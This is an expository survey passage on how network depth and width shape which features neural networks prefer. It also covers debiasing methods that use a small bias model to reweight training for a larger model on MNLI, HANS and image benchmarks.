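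Parity often appears beside the sawtooth as an example, but the classical result on parity is about logic circuits. Håstad proved in 1986 that shallow circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates need exponentially many gates to compute it. ReLU networks can represent parity easily because they can add their inputs. For ten numbers that are each +1 or −1, parity is the product. Their sum has eleven possible values, and the product changes sign from each value to the next, so a single hidden layer of about ten units is enough. Qiu and colleagues' network had far more units than it needed to represent this product, but it was still slow to learn it.

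### A deep network needs a coarse pattern to start from

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) asked in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* whether gradient training can find the functions that only deep networks represent efficiently. They used fractals, which repeat the same pattern at finer and finer scales. The simplest is the Cantor set, built by removing the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on for n rounds. Positive examples come from the pieces that remain and negative ones from the gaps.

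A deep network can handle such data by folding the identical pieces on top of one another, so the next layers process them all at once. For 30 rounds, a network with 61 layers of ten units makes no errors. A two-layer network needs a width of more than 12,000, according to the lower limit that Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove for shallower networks.

The researchers can also choose which gaps the negative examples come from. They define an approximation curve P(j), the share of examples classified correctly by a rule that labels points in the gaps from the first j rounds negative and everything else positive. Half the examples are positive, so P(0) is 0.5. If the negative examples are spread evenly over five rounds, the curve rises by 0.1 per round from 0.5 to 1. If they all come from the last round, the curve stays at 0.5 until the final step, and a shallow network can do little better than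 guess.

The deep network also fails in this second case. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that, with high probability, no weight in a randomly initialised network has a gradient larger than 5 × (P(n′) − 1/2), where n′ is a number of rounds that depends only logarithmically on the size of the network. For five layers of 100 units and 99% confidence, n′ is 42, and doubling the width adds three or four. If there are more than n′ rounds and all the negative examples come from the last one, P(n′) is 1/2 and the gradient is zero.

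After 42 rounds, the remaining pieces cover less than a ten-millionth of the interval, so the kinks of a random network's units almost certainly miss them all. The network's output is then a straight line on each piece. Within a piece, the positive examples lie symmetrically on both sides of the negative ones, so a straight line has the same average value for both classes. The two classes' contributions to the gradient therefore cancel, which leaves training with no initial direction.

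From this, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjecture that if shallow networks can barely beat guessing on some data, gradient training of a deep network will fail too. They prove this only for Cantor sets on a line, with one loss function and one way of setting the initial weights. Their experiments fit the conjecture. They trained networks of various depths and widths on 50,000 points from a two-dimensional Cantor set built in five rounds. When the negative examples were spread evenly, wide five-layer networks made almost no errors, and deeper networks were more accurate for the same number of parameters. As more of the negative examples came from the later rounds, the accuracy of the best five-layer network fell sharply. One of the other fractals they tested, the Sierpinski triangle, did not show this decline when the network was wide enough, possibly because five rounds make the task too easy.

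If the conjecture holds for real data, depth helps with a complex core feature mainly when a cruder version of that feature already predicts the label better than chance. A shallow network could learn the cruder version too, so a small model meant to learn only the bias would usually learn part of the core feature as well. However, a shallow network may still be very slow to learn a feature that it can represent, such as the product of ten numbers.

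### How depth widens a lead

The effect of depth on preference is easiest to calculate in a linear network, one without activation functions. Suppose that a feature reaches the output through L weights in sequence, so that its overall weight w is their product. Let s be the feature's strength, the average product of its value and the label, which is +1 or −1. A feature is strong if it has large values and agrees reliably with the label. If all L weights are equal to u, each grows at the speed s · uᴸ⁻¹, and their product grows at the speed

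dw/dt = L · s · w^(2 − 2/L).

Now take two features with strengths 2 and 1, both starting at w = 0.001, and stop when the stronger one reaches 1.

With one layer, the network learns each feature at a constant speed. The stronger feature takes about 0.5 units of time to learn, and the weaker one gains half as much in that time, reaching 0.50.

With two layers, the speed is proportional to w, so growth is exponential. By the time the stronger feature has grown by a factor of 1,000, the weaker one has grown by the square root of 1,000, or about 32, and has reached 0.032.

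With three layers, w^(−1/3) falls at the constant speed s. For the stronger feature it has to fall from 10 to 1, which takes 4.5 units of time. For the weaker feature it falls only from 10 to 5.5 in that time, so w is 5.5⁻³, or 0.006.

| Layers (L) | Weaker feature's weight, both starting at 0.001 | Weaker feature's weight, both starting at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.32 |
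| 3 | 0.006 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.20 |

Depth increases a twofold difference in feature strength to more than a hundredfold, but only if the weights start small. If they start at 0.1, the weaker feature is still at a fifth of the stronger one even with ten layers. Most of the change comes from adding the second and third layers.

Dividing the growth speed by w gives the relative growth rate, L · s · w^(1 − 2/L). With two layers, this rate depends only on the feature's strength. With three or more, it also increases with w, so if two features are equally strong but one starts with a slightly larger w, the ratio between their w values grows during training.

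The calculation assumes that the weights start small and balanced (equal across layers) and that each feature has its own chain of weights. It also assumes no saturation, meaning that neither feature has yet reduced the errors from which both learn, so it covers only the early phase of training.

This last assumption matters because, in a fully connected linear network with a single output, both features can share one chain. The first layer then aligns with a mixture of the two in proportion to their strengths, and the later layers scale up the whole mixture. If the starting weights are small enough, the weaker feature ends up with about half the weight of the stronger one at any depth. Depth can widen the gap only where the features pass through separate chains, for example because they help to distinguish different classes or because different hidden units have specialised in them.

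Nor does the formula contain anything specific to bias features. Depth favours the stronger feature, and in some datasets that is the core feature.

### Low rank and the role of the initial weights

Researchers usually describe this narrowing in terms of rank. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it transmits each of a set of perpendicular directions, and its rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. In a trained network hardly any are exactly zero, so a continuous measure is more useful. A common definition of effective rank first divides each singular value by their sum, which gives shares pᵢ, and then takes

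effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

With two singular values, the effective rank is 2 if they are equal and just above 1 if one is much larger than the other. If the overall weights in the example with a starting value of 0.001 are used as the singular values, the effective rank is 1.89 with one layer, 1.15 with two and 1.04 with three.

Several groups have found such a low-rank bias in deeper networks. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) credits Huh and colleagues, among others, with showing that deep networks tend towards low-rank solutions. Morwani and colleagues list Huh's work as one of the few studies of this bias in nonlinear networks. They report that in linear networks, training from small enough weights greedily increases the rank step by step. In *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, Jacot (2022) found that training very deep ReLU networks with a penalty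 on squared weights favours low-rank functions, and that at suitable depths the learned function has about the same rank as the true one.

Two recent papers derive a low-rank bias without such a penalty. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) studied ReLU networks that start with very small weights. The point where all weights are zero is a saddle, where the gradient is zero but the loss decreases in some directions. Training stays near this point until the weights escape along one of these directions, and then the loss drops suddenly. Along any escape direction, the size of the weights follows a growth law of the same form as in the linear example.

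They prove that along the fastest escape, the deeper layers are close to rank one. In layer ℓ, the largest singular value exceeds every other by a factor that grows at least like ℓ^(1/4). This guarantee is weak at ordinary depths, since ℓ^(1/4) is only 2 at layer 16, and it constrains the first few layers very little. In one example, with eight points on a circle and alternating labels, they found an escape with a rank-two first layer that is faster than any escape with rank one in every layer.

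Bantzis and colleagues' experiment on MNIST shows a clearer pattern than the guarantee requires. In a six-layer network with small initial weights, one singular value dominated every layer after training escaped the first saddle, most strongly in layers 4 to 6. By the end of training, a second was also large. They conjecture that training passes through a series of saddles, with a suitable form of rank rising at each one until the network fits the data. If so, the low-rank phase is temporary whenever fitting the training labels requires more than one direction.

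In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026) isolated the effect of depth at the end of training. They studied a deep linear network whose input features are free parameters, a common simplified model of a classifier's last layers. Trained classifiers often reach neural collapse, an arrangement in which all classes are equally far apart. With ten classes, this requires nine equally strong directions.

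Low-rank solutions have an advantage in such a network because they shrink less when the matrices are multiplied. If four matrices each have an overall size of 1, spread equally over nine directions, their product has a size of 9^(−3/2), or 0.037. With two directions, the product has a size of 2^(−3/2), or 0.354, which is almost ten times as large. With eleven matrices, it is about 1,800 times as large. A larger product gives larger logits, which make predictions more confident and so lower the training loss. However, the low-rank solution also puts the classes closer together relative to the size of the logits, which makes the classifier less robust.

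Garrod and colleagues prove that neural collapse stops being the best solution once the network is deep enough and there are at least four to six classes, although training can still end at that solution. In the limit of infinite depth, the best solution in the family they consider arranges the classes evenly around a circle, which uses only two dimensions.

Whether training reaches a low-rank solution depends on the initial weights. For a special initialisation, Garrod and colleagues derive the same growth law as in the linear example, with an added factor for saturation. While the logits are small, a network with three or more matrices moves away from neural collapse because larger singular values grow faster. Neural collapse becomes stable once the logits pass a certain size. This threshold rises with depth, so the singular values of a deeper network have more time to become unequal.

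Width has the opposite effect because, in a very wide network with random initial weights, the first steps of training strengthen all nine directions almost equally, which leaves little initial inequality for depth to amplify. Garrod and colleagues confirmed both tendencies by attaching fully connected ReLU layers to a ResNet-20 and training it on MNIST and CIFAR-10. More layers lowered the effective rank of the logits, especially on MNIST, while greater width generally raised it. Across 45 networks trained on MNIST, those with a lower effective rank tended to have worse test accuracy.

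None of these experiments contained a designated bias feature, and a low rank does not show whether the network has dropped a feature, or which one. A single direction can carry a weighted sum of colour and shape, and a two-class problem needs only one direction at the output, whichever features the network uses. DeNetDM's theorem about depth and rank depends on inferring reliance on a bias feature from low rank, and that inference therefore needs further assumptions about how the network encodes the bias and core features.

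### Depth and shortcut bias in controlled data

Hermann and colleagues measured reliance on each feature directly. In their synthetic data, each example has a label of +1 or −1 and two hidden values, one for the core feature and one for the bias feature, which they call the shortcut. Each value comes from a bell curve centred above zero if the label is +1 and below zero if it is −1. The farther the centre is from zero, the higher the feature's predictivity, which is the probability that the value's sign matches the label.

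The researchers set availability separately. They assign each of the two features a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, multiply its value by an amplification factor, and add the two vectors to form the input. Only the ratio of the two factors matters. A ratio of 64 amplifies the shortcut 64 times as much as the other feature without making it more informative. In other experiments, they made a feature less available by first passing it through several layers of a random network, and trained networks preferred the feature that had passed through fewer layers.

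The researchers give each network 900 combinations of the two hidden values, spread evenly over a grid, and record its answers. A reliance score of 1 means that the answers follow only the shortcut, −1 that they follow only the core feature, and 0 that they depend equally on both. Because a good classifier should sometimes use the shortcut a little, the researchers define shortcut bias as the network's score minus that of the statistically optimal classifier, which they obtain with linear discriminant analysis.

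Hermann and colleagues trained ReLU networks over a grid of widths and depths, averaging ten runs per combination. They set predictivity to 0.85 for the shortcut and 0.9 for the core feature, with an availability ratio of 64. Given the correlation they set between the two values, the optimal classifier gives the core value about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut value. It is right 90.7% of the time, compared with 90% for the core feature alone, so using the shortcut adds little accuracy. Even so, shortcut bias rose with depth on the same data. They draw no corresponding conclusion about width.

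Adding layers at a fixed width also adds parameters, so testing different depths at only one width would not separate the effect of depth from that of parameter count. Varying the width as well makes it less likely that parameter count alone explains the trend. The result still comes from one kind of artificial data and fully connected networks trained on 3,200 examples.

Linear networks, which have no activation function, showed almost no shortcut bias. With one hidden layer, they stayed close to the optimal classifier over a range of predictivities and availability ratios, while ReLU networks did not. When two features were equally predictive and the availability ratio was 32, networks with ReLU or tanh activations were more biased than a linear network.

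This is consistent with the linear example, in which the stronger feature is learned faster, because that calculation covers only early training. Hermann and colleagues trained with squared error, and a linear network that minimises it ends at the same decision rule however the inputs are scaled, because it gives a smaller input a larger weight. With enough training, a linear network can therefore lose its early preference for the amplified feature. A ReLU network can reduce the remaining error in many other ways and need not reach the optimal rule.

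The researchers found a similar preference when they tested ResNet-18 on images. In pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where each colour encoded one of the hidden values, the network relied too much on the larger shape, even when that shape was less predictive. In versions of Waterbirds, enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or turning the background grey improved accuracy on birds in the wrong surroundings. These experiments support the idea of availability, but they do not compare depths.

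### What kernels can explain

Hermann and colleagues also give a theoretical explanation for the difference between linear and ReLU networks, using the neural tangent kernel. This kernel measures how much training on one example changes the network's output on another, and it stays fixed during training if the network is infinitely wide. We can then split the output into patterns, called eigenfunctions, that the network learns independently. It learns patterns with larger eigenvalues faster.

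A linear network on the synthetic data has only one pattern with a non-zero eigenvalue. Hermann and colleagues find that slightly rescaling either feature changes the function this network learns by the same amount, whatever the features' availability. A ReLU network with one hidden layer is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a · μ, where a is the feature's availability and μ is the distance of its bell curve's centre from zero.

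This shows how much more available a feature must be to offset its lower predictivity. A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to a μ of 1.28, and 0.85 to 1.04. The less predictive feature therefore has more influence once it is about 1.24 times as available as the other. The ratio in the experiment was far higher, at 64.

The theorem predicts the direction of the bias but gives little indication of its size. The first eight derivatives used to measure sensitivity are the same for the features, and a difference appears only in the ninth. The proof also assumes that the examples of each class lie close together, and it replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. Most importantly, the theorem covers only networks with a single hidden layer, so it cannot explain why the bias grew with depth.

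Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, object to the assumption of small spread. They study linear networks on data that form clusters, with most examples in clusters that share the bias feature. Patterns that match the large clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. Those patterns also keep more influence after training. If the cluster centres are perpendicular and lie at a distance of 1 from the origin, the final weight of a cluster's direction is

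share of examples / (spread + share of examples),

where the spread is the variance within clusters.

Suppose two bias-aligned clusters each contain 47.5% of the examples and two bias-conflicting clusters each contain 2.5%. With a spread of 0.1, the weights are 0.83 for an aligned cluster and 0.20 for a conflicting one. With a spread of 0.001, they are 0.998 and 0.96, so the imbalance between the clusters hardly affects them. Assuming a small spread therefore hides the effect of the imbalance, which would appear in real datasets because their examples are more scattered.

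The two papers measure different things, so they conflict less than they appear to. Lim and colleagues calculate the weights of the linear function with the lowest squared error on the training distribution. A linear network that learns this function relies on the shortcut exactly as much as the training data justify, so its bias would still be about zero on Hermann and colleagues' measure. But the network may fail badly on data where the shortcut no longer correlates with the label. A method that only removed reliance on the shortcut beyond that of the optimal classifier would not prevent this failure.

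Lim and colleagues tested their account on nonlinear networks by measuring how closely a set of labels matches the top patterns of the kernel. In a pretrained ResNet-18, labels based on the shortcut matched them better than the true labels did, on both Waterbirds and CelebA. But they had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so this is a weaker test than one with labels fixed in advance. On MNIST digits with a corner patch as the bias feature, the match improved as the patch grew from one pixel to 49.

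The paper acknowledges several limits. Its theory concerns linear networks on an idealised mixture of clusters, and the part about learning speed assumes infinite width. Moving a cluster centre further from the origin raises the eigenvalue but can lower the final weight, so predictions based on the kernel may be wrong about which feature dominates after training. The paper's measure can also miss some shortcuts when a stronger one is present.

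Under this kind of theory, depth also cannot change which features a linear network prefers. In the limit of infinite width, adding layers multiplies the whole kernel by a constant, as Lim and colleagues note, so every feature is learned faster by the same factor. The earlier linear example differs because of its initial weights. It assumes that they start tiny and grow a great deal, whereas the kernel stays fixed when weights hardly change relative to their starting values. Hermann and colleagues used a standard initialisation and networks of moderate width, which neither limit describes well, so the cause of the depth effect they measured is still an open question.

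### Ability and use

Their experiment nevertheless shows that a network that can represent more complex features does not necessarily make more use of them. Both features in the width and depth grid are linear, so even the smallest network could represent the best classifier. Adding layers allowed the networks to represent more, yet they used the less available core feature less.

Adding depth can make a network use a core feature more if the shallower network could not represent that feature well. On the sawtooth, or on fractal data with a coarse pattern to start from, a deep network finds structure that a shallow network of reasonable width cannot. This benefit shrinks once the shallower network can learn the core feature. Nam and colleagues' Colored MNIST network could already learn the core feature, so the greater expressive power of a deeper network is no reason to expect less reliance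 on colour. Comparisons of model sizes on real data are needed to establish how often each case occurs.

Depth tends to concentrate a network on its strongest features when the initial weights are small, while width counteracts this. The theory therefore suggests that a deep, narrow network and a shallow, wide one should differ most in which features they prefer, provided the bias feature is stronger than the core feature and each has its own path through the network. Two networks of different depths may show little difference in preference if both are very wide or start from large weights.

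## Training a small model first and correcting a large one with it

The simplest methods that use a small model to capture the bias feature have two stages. Researchers first train the small model on the biased data in the ordinary way and freeze it. They then train the main model on the same data, using the small model's predictions to reduce the influence of examples that the small model gets right. After training, they discard the small model and use only the main model to make predictions.

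### How the small model steers the main one

The small model's predictions can enter the main model's training through a product of experts or through example weights. With two classes, let b be the probability that the small model gives to the right label, and p the probability that the main model gives to it. The main model's error signal, meaning the size of the gradient on its logit, is then

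product of experts: 1 − pb / (pb + (1 − p)(1 − b))

example weights: (1 − b)(1 − p)

If the main model is undecided, p is 0.5 and the product's error signal is 1 − b, where b is the probability the small model gives to the right label. The signal is 0.1 when b is 0.9, 0.5 when b is 0.5 (the same as in ordinary training), and 0.9 when b is 0.1.

| Small model's probability for the right label | Product, main model at 0.5 | Weights, main model at 0.5 | Product, main model at 0.9 | Weights, main model at 0.9 |
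|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

With either method, an undecided main model gets nine times as strong a signal from the example in the bottom row as from the one in the top row. The methods differ once the main model has learned something. If it gives the right label a probability of 0.9 and the small model gives it 0.1, the two cancel out in the product, which leaves a signal of 0.50, whereas the weighted loss leaves only 0.09. The product keeps the signal strong until the main model is confident enough to outweigh the small model's mistake.

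The same arithmetic shows how the correction removes the push to learn a bias feature. Suppose that colour agrees with the label in 90% of the examples, and that the small model has learned only colour and gives the label it indicates a probability of 0.9. If the main model still gives both labels equal probability, the aligned examples push it towards using colour with a force of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the conflicting examples push it away with a force of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the two cancel. For shape, both groups push in the same direction, with a total force of 0.18. This is the same as in an ordinary network that has already learned the bias, so the correction does not make shape any faster to learn.

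This balance requires the small model to have the right degree of confidence. If it gave the label indicated by colour a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the aligned examples would contribute 0.009 and the conflicting ones 0.099, and training would push the main model to predict against the colour. Freezing the small model does not always work. Clark and colleagues tried it in later work and ended up training both models together.

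### A very small language model on MNLI

Earlier uses of the product of experts needed a bias model built for a known bias, such as one that is given only the hypothesis of a sentence pair. Sanh and colleagues wanted a method that didn't require knowing the bias in advance, so they gave their TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters, the complete input and the same training examples as BERT-base.

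To find out what TinyBERT had learned from MNLI, the researchers sorted by hand 1,000 training examples that it got wrong with high confidence. It had wrongly predicted contradiction in 46% of them, and nearly all of these (43% of the total) had a negation word in the hypothesis. It had wrongly predicted entailment in 51%, and in most of these (also 43% of the total) the two sentences shared at least five words. Two known biases thus fit 86% of the errors. This is only suggestive, because the researchers knew which patterns to look for and five shared words are probably common in such pairs anyway. The HANS test gives clearer evidence, since TinyBERT was right in 99.8% of the cases where the overlap rule gives the right answer and in 0.4% of those where it gives the wrong one.

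The next table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over six runs. The "hard" examples are MNLI test pairs that a model cannot classify from the hypothesis alone. In the last row, the training loss is the product's loss plus 0.3 times the ordinary loss.

| Model | MNLI | HANS, overlap rule right | HANS, overlap rule wrong | MNLI, hard examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 66.9 | 99.8 | 0.4 | 46.7 |
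| BERT-base, ordinary training | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 | 77.0 |
| BERT-base, product of experts | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 | 76.5 |
| BERT-base, mixed loss | 83.3 | 94.5 | 41.4 | 77.6 |

The correction more than doubled BERT-base's accuracy on HANS cases where the overlap rule fails, but lowered it by 17 points on cases where the rule holds. Each kind makes up half of HANS, so overall accuracy rose only from 62.4% to 68.8%. Part of the gain where the rule fails therefore comes from the model predicting implication less often when many words match. Accuracy on MNLI fell by about three points. It hardly changed on the hard MNLI examples, although TinyBERT had evidently learned the negation bias as well.

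The gains were also uneven within HANS. When the hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise, accuracy on the misleading cases rose from 10% to 36%. When it was a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a subordinate clause, accuracy rose from 18% to 54%.

Results on other tasks were mixed. FEVER is a dataset of claims for a model to check against evidence, and its "symmetric" test set removes the clues in the claims' wording. The correction raised accuracy on this set from 55.1% to 60.0%, but other researchers had reached 66.3% with a bias model built for the purpose. On SQuAD, where a model finds the answer to a question in a passage, the correction lowered the F1 score, which measures overlap with the right answer, from 88.7 to 83.1. On two versions with misleading sentences added, it changed the score by at most one point, while the mixed loss raised it by about two to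 three points. Sanh and colleagues suspect that the small model had learned useful information about this task, so removing all of it hurt performance.

The method also depends on having enough counterexamples. Sanh and colleagues took 20,000 MNLI examples and put before each hypothesis a digit that matched the correct label with a chosen probability. When the digit was right at least 60% of the time, BERT-base lost accuracy more slowly with the correction than without it. As the probability approached 100%, the corrected model's accuracy also fell, because the digit was wrong in hardly any examples.

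### When the small model learns too much

Sanh and colleagues also varied the size of the small model from 4.4 to 41.4 million parameters, keeping the training data and the main model the same. As the small model grew, the main model at first did better on HANS and slightly worse on MNLI. When the small model grew further, the main model's accuracy on MNLI dropped sharply.

When corrected with the largest of the small models, which had 41.4 million parameters, BERT-base reached 97% accuracy on the HANS cases that defy the overlap rule but only 3% on those that obey it. Its average was 50%, no better than guessing. On MNLI it scored 28%, below the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. BERT-base did well on the cases that defy the rule because it almost never predicted implication on HANS, not because it had learned to ignore word overlap. Accuracy on those cases alone would have made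 the correction look successful.

A more capable small model gets many examples right by using core features, and the product of experts does not distinguish these from examples the small model gets right through a bias. In both cases, the main model is penalized little for being wrong. In a two-class problem, if the small model gives the right label a probability of 0.99 and the main model gives it only 0.1, the combined probability is still 0.92. Most of the remaining training signal comes from examples where the small model is confidently wrong and the main model has to predict the opposite. If the main model learns mainly to predict the opposite of a capable small model, it will be wrong wherever the small model is right, which would explain an accuracy below chance.

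The sweep shows that restricting the small model matters for this method, but not that smaller models rely more on bias features. A larger model could rely on the same biases just as much and also learn more of the task.

### Limiting the data instead of the size

*Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) restricts the bias model's training data rather than its size. The model is a full copy of BERT-base, trained for three passes on only 2,000 of MNLI's roughly 392,000 training examples. It then makes predictions for the remaining examples, which it cannot have memorised.

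They based this on an experiment in which they appended a digit to 30% of the MNLI examples as an artificial clue. In 60% to 90% of those examples, the digit named the right label. Early in training, BERT-base reached 100% accuracy on test examples with a correct digit and fell to nearly 0% on examples with a wrong one. A snapshot of the model from this phase relies on the bias, but its predictions are not confident. After one pass through 5,000 examples, most predictions had a probability of about 0.4, slightly above the one-third expected from guessing among three labels. Several passes through a smaller sample gave much more confident predictions.

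Utama and colleagues chose the sample size and number of passes so that the bias model reached 60% to 70% accuracy on unseen training examples and made more than 90% of its predictions at a confidence above 0.9. They did not use the challenge tests for this choice. For QQP, a dataset in which a model has to recognise duplicate questions, 500 examples and four passes were enough. Such a bias model is far more confident than its accuracy justifies, so by the earlier arithmetic it should push the main model somewhat beyond neutrality, towards answering against the bias.

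With the product of experts, the main model scored 80.7% on MNLI and 68.5% on HANS overall. Sanh and colleagues got 81.4% and 68.8% using a small model with less than a twenty-fifth of the parameters. Example weights gave almost the same result, 81.4% and 68.6%. The bias model can therefore be far larger than the 41-million-parameter one that ruined the main model in the capacity sweep, if it stops learning early enough. This supports the explanation based on the order of learning, because limiting either the parameters or the training examples can keep a model at the stage where it knows mainly the easy features.

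The data-limited model performed fairly consistently across ten random seeds. Nine copies scored between 61% and 65% on MNLI, and the tenth failed to learn and guessed at random, which is easy to notice. The nine working copies were right on 79% to 85% of the examples that a simple word-overlap model gets right, and on 56% to 59% of those it gets wrong. The lower range is well above the 33% expected from guessing, so these copies had learned more than word overlap. They may have learned other biases, and they probably also learned some of the task itself.

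Utama and colleagues gradually weaken the correction to recover part of the accuracy lost on ordinary data. They raise the small model's probabilities to a power α, rescale them to sum to one, and lower α from 1 to 0.8 over the course of training. At α = 0.8, a two-class prediction of 0.9 becomes about 0.85. With the product of experts, weakening the correction this way raised accuracy on MNLI by 1.2 points and lowered accuracy on HANS by 1.7. In a separate test on question pairs, they lowered α to 0, so training ended without any correction. Performance on the challenge test fell back to that of an uncorrected model, because the incentive to use the bias returns as soon as the correction stops.

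### The "too-good-to-be-true" argument

In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) applied the method to images and gave a general reason for it. Recognising objects took evolution millions of years and engineers decades of work. If a trivially simple system appears to solve such a hard problem, it has probably found a regularity of the particular dataset, and we should distrust the solution. The argument limits the usual preference for simple explanations to problems not known to be hard. It depends on judging difficulty correctly, because an easy problem may well have a correct simple solution.

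Their small network has one convolutional layer with four channels and a linear activation, followed by a classification layer. Without a non-linear operation between the layers, it amounts to a linear classifier. For each training image x with label y, the weight in the main network's loss is

1 − p(y|x),

where p(y|x) is the probability that the trained small network gives to the right label. The researchers divide the weights by their sum within each batch, the group of images used for one training step. Down-weighting some images therefore strengthens the others.

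They tested the method on all 45 pairs of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, with 9,000 training images per pair. A randomly chosen 30% of the images in each class carried an artificial shortcut. In one version, it was a line of three pixels in the upper left corner, red for one class and blue for the other. In the other, it was a faint pattern of noise spread over the whole image. The test images had the shortcut of their own class, the shortcut of the opposite class, or none.

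Ordinary training produced ResNet-56 networks that did very well when the shortcut was right and poorly when it was misleading. Networks trained with the small network's weights had similarly high accuracy on all three test sets. When Dagaev and colleagues took the weights from a second ResNet-56 instead, the resulting networks did better than ordinary ones when the shortcut was misleading, but worse than those trained with the small network's weights. They also lost accuracy on the other two test sets.

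A simple classifier could tell with 91.5% accuracy whether an image carried the line shortcut from the weight the small network gave it, compared with 70.0% from the large network's weights. Always answering "no shortcut" would also score 70%, because 70% of the images had none, so the large network's weights contained practically no usable information about the shortcut. This is probably because the large network had learned to classify nearly all its training images confidently, with or without the shortcut, which left their weights close to zero. The comparison shows that a large network trained for long on all the data is a poor detector of biased examples. It does not show whether a large network would do better if its training stopped early or if it made predictions only for unseen images, as in the method of Utama and colleagues.

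The correction helped less on pairs that are easy to tell apart, such as frogs and ships. A linear classifier can presumably learn something about the objects themselves in these pairs, so its weights also reduce the influence of useful images. This is a milder form of what happened in the capacity sweep. Dagaev and colleagues acknowledge that no simple procedure guarantees a suitable small network.

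The shortcut in these experiments was also easier to remove than most, because 70% of the images did not contain it. Nearly all the others could be removed, and the main network would still have about 6,300 images to learn from. In Colored MNIST at 99% alignment, the same procedure would leave mainly the 600 images that conflict with the shortcut.

### Does the small network really learn only the shortcut?

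Dagaev and colleagues also propose using the small network to check a dataset for shortcuts. If it scores almost as well as a large network on a supposedly difficult dataset, the dataset probably contains a shortcut. On a version of Colored MNIST, a classifier with no hidden layer scored 0.970 and a ResNet-56 scored 0.999. On digits without the colour cue, the small network's accuracy fell to 0.617 and the large one's to 0.384.

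The small network apparently used shape more than the large network did, which is the reverse of what one would expect if small networks were confined to surface features and large ones went beyond them. It could learn digit shape, since it reached 0.908 when trained on ordinary digits. As a bias model, it would therefore have learned part of the core feature. The figures varied considerably between runs, with standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.13. Digits without the colour cue were also new to both networks, so some of the gap may reflect how each reacts to unfamiliar images. But the result agrees with Hermann and colleagues' finding that deeper networks relied more on the more available feature.

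Dagaev and colleagues found a different pattern on small photographs from 200 classes, each redrawn in a texture specific to its class. Without the texture cue, both networks had an accuracy close to the 0.005 expected from guessing. When trained on the original photographs, the small network reached only 0.085 and the large one 0.414. The small network would be a suitable bias model here because it can hardly learn the core feature, even though it depends on texture no more than the large network does.

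A test on text gave a result similar to that on Colored MNIST. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examined a popular dataset of real and fake news articles in which all the real ones come from a single news agency. A linear classifier based on word frequencies and a fine-tuned DistilBERT, a much larger pretrained language model, both did almost perfectly on articles from the same topics. On articles about new topics, the linear classifier lost 5.2 points of average precision, a measure of how well it ranks fake articles above real ones, and DistilBERT lost 12.9. On a separate dataset of short political claims, both were close to guessing. The linear classifier would have helped detect the shortcut, but DistilBERT's greater capacity was not enough to make it go beyond that shortcut.

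There is also evidence that a small model can be unable to stop relying on a shortcut. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) describes an artificial task in which one-layer models trained with a strong imbalance reached 90% to 100% accuracy on examples where the shortcut worked and 1% to 20% where it misled. They stayed at those levels for all 15,000 epochs. Two-layer models could abandon the shortcut, but not under every level of imbalance. The one-layer models' inability to do so makes a small model useful in the two-stage recipe. Large models don't need to avoid the bias by themselves, because the recipe is meant to correct them.

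### Discarding examples that were not a problem

Both versions of the correction assume that the main model would use the bias wherever the small model does. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested this assumption with TinyBERT and BERT-base. They took the MNLI and FEVER examples that both models classify correctly, removed one word at a time and recorded how much the logit of the right label changed, which gave a profile of the words each model depends on. Two human annotators compared the profiles for 250 examples per setting, and the researchers used these judgements to set a threshold for counting profiles as different.

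The models depended on clearly different words in 1,973 of 6,090 MNLI examples (32%) and in close to half of the FEVER examples. In one example, TinyBERT predicted a contradiction mostly from the word "never", while BERT-base used several relevant words from both sentences. Down-weighting such an example discards useful training data to prevent a mistake that the main model was not making. However, Amirkhani and Pilehvar point out that a main model that relies on different words may be using another bias.

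Some newer methods use the bias model's output for more than giving less weight to the examples it gets right. In *DBR*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) first find the words that most influence a trained language model's answer. A bias model then tries to predict the label from these words alone. The more confident it is, the more often the procedure hides the words during training, and the main model learns to give similar answers with and without them. All examples keep their normal weight in the ordinary loss. BERT-base trained this way stayed at 84.5% on MNLI and rose from 62.4% to 68.6% on HANS. The product of experts reaches about the same HANS score but loses three to four points on MNLI. DBR did worse than example weighting on a test of question pairs with many shared words, where it raised the score from 33.5 to 41.8 and example weighting had reached 57.4.

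Fazla and Hashemi use the two-stage recipe only to choose training data, and their bias model need not be small. After every epoch, they weight each example by exp(−loss / median loss), which gives a weight of 1 at zero loss, 0.37 at the median and 0.007 at five times the median. Training therefore concentrates increasingly on examples the model already fits well. They then freeze this model, train a second one in a product of experts with it, and record each example's average loss under each model during training. A high loss under the bias model indicates that the example probably conflicts with the bias, and a high loss under the second model indicates that its core feature is difficult.

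They use these scores to select 10% of the training set and train a new network on it in the ordinary way. On Waterbirds, training on the roughly 480 selected images gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 81.2% for a network trained on all the images with balanced classes, but average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. On a Colored MNIST dataset with 99.5% aligned examples, worst-group accuracy rose from 56.6% to 83.4%. The recipe can therefore separate the two kinds of difficulty well enough to select data even when the bias model is not small.

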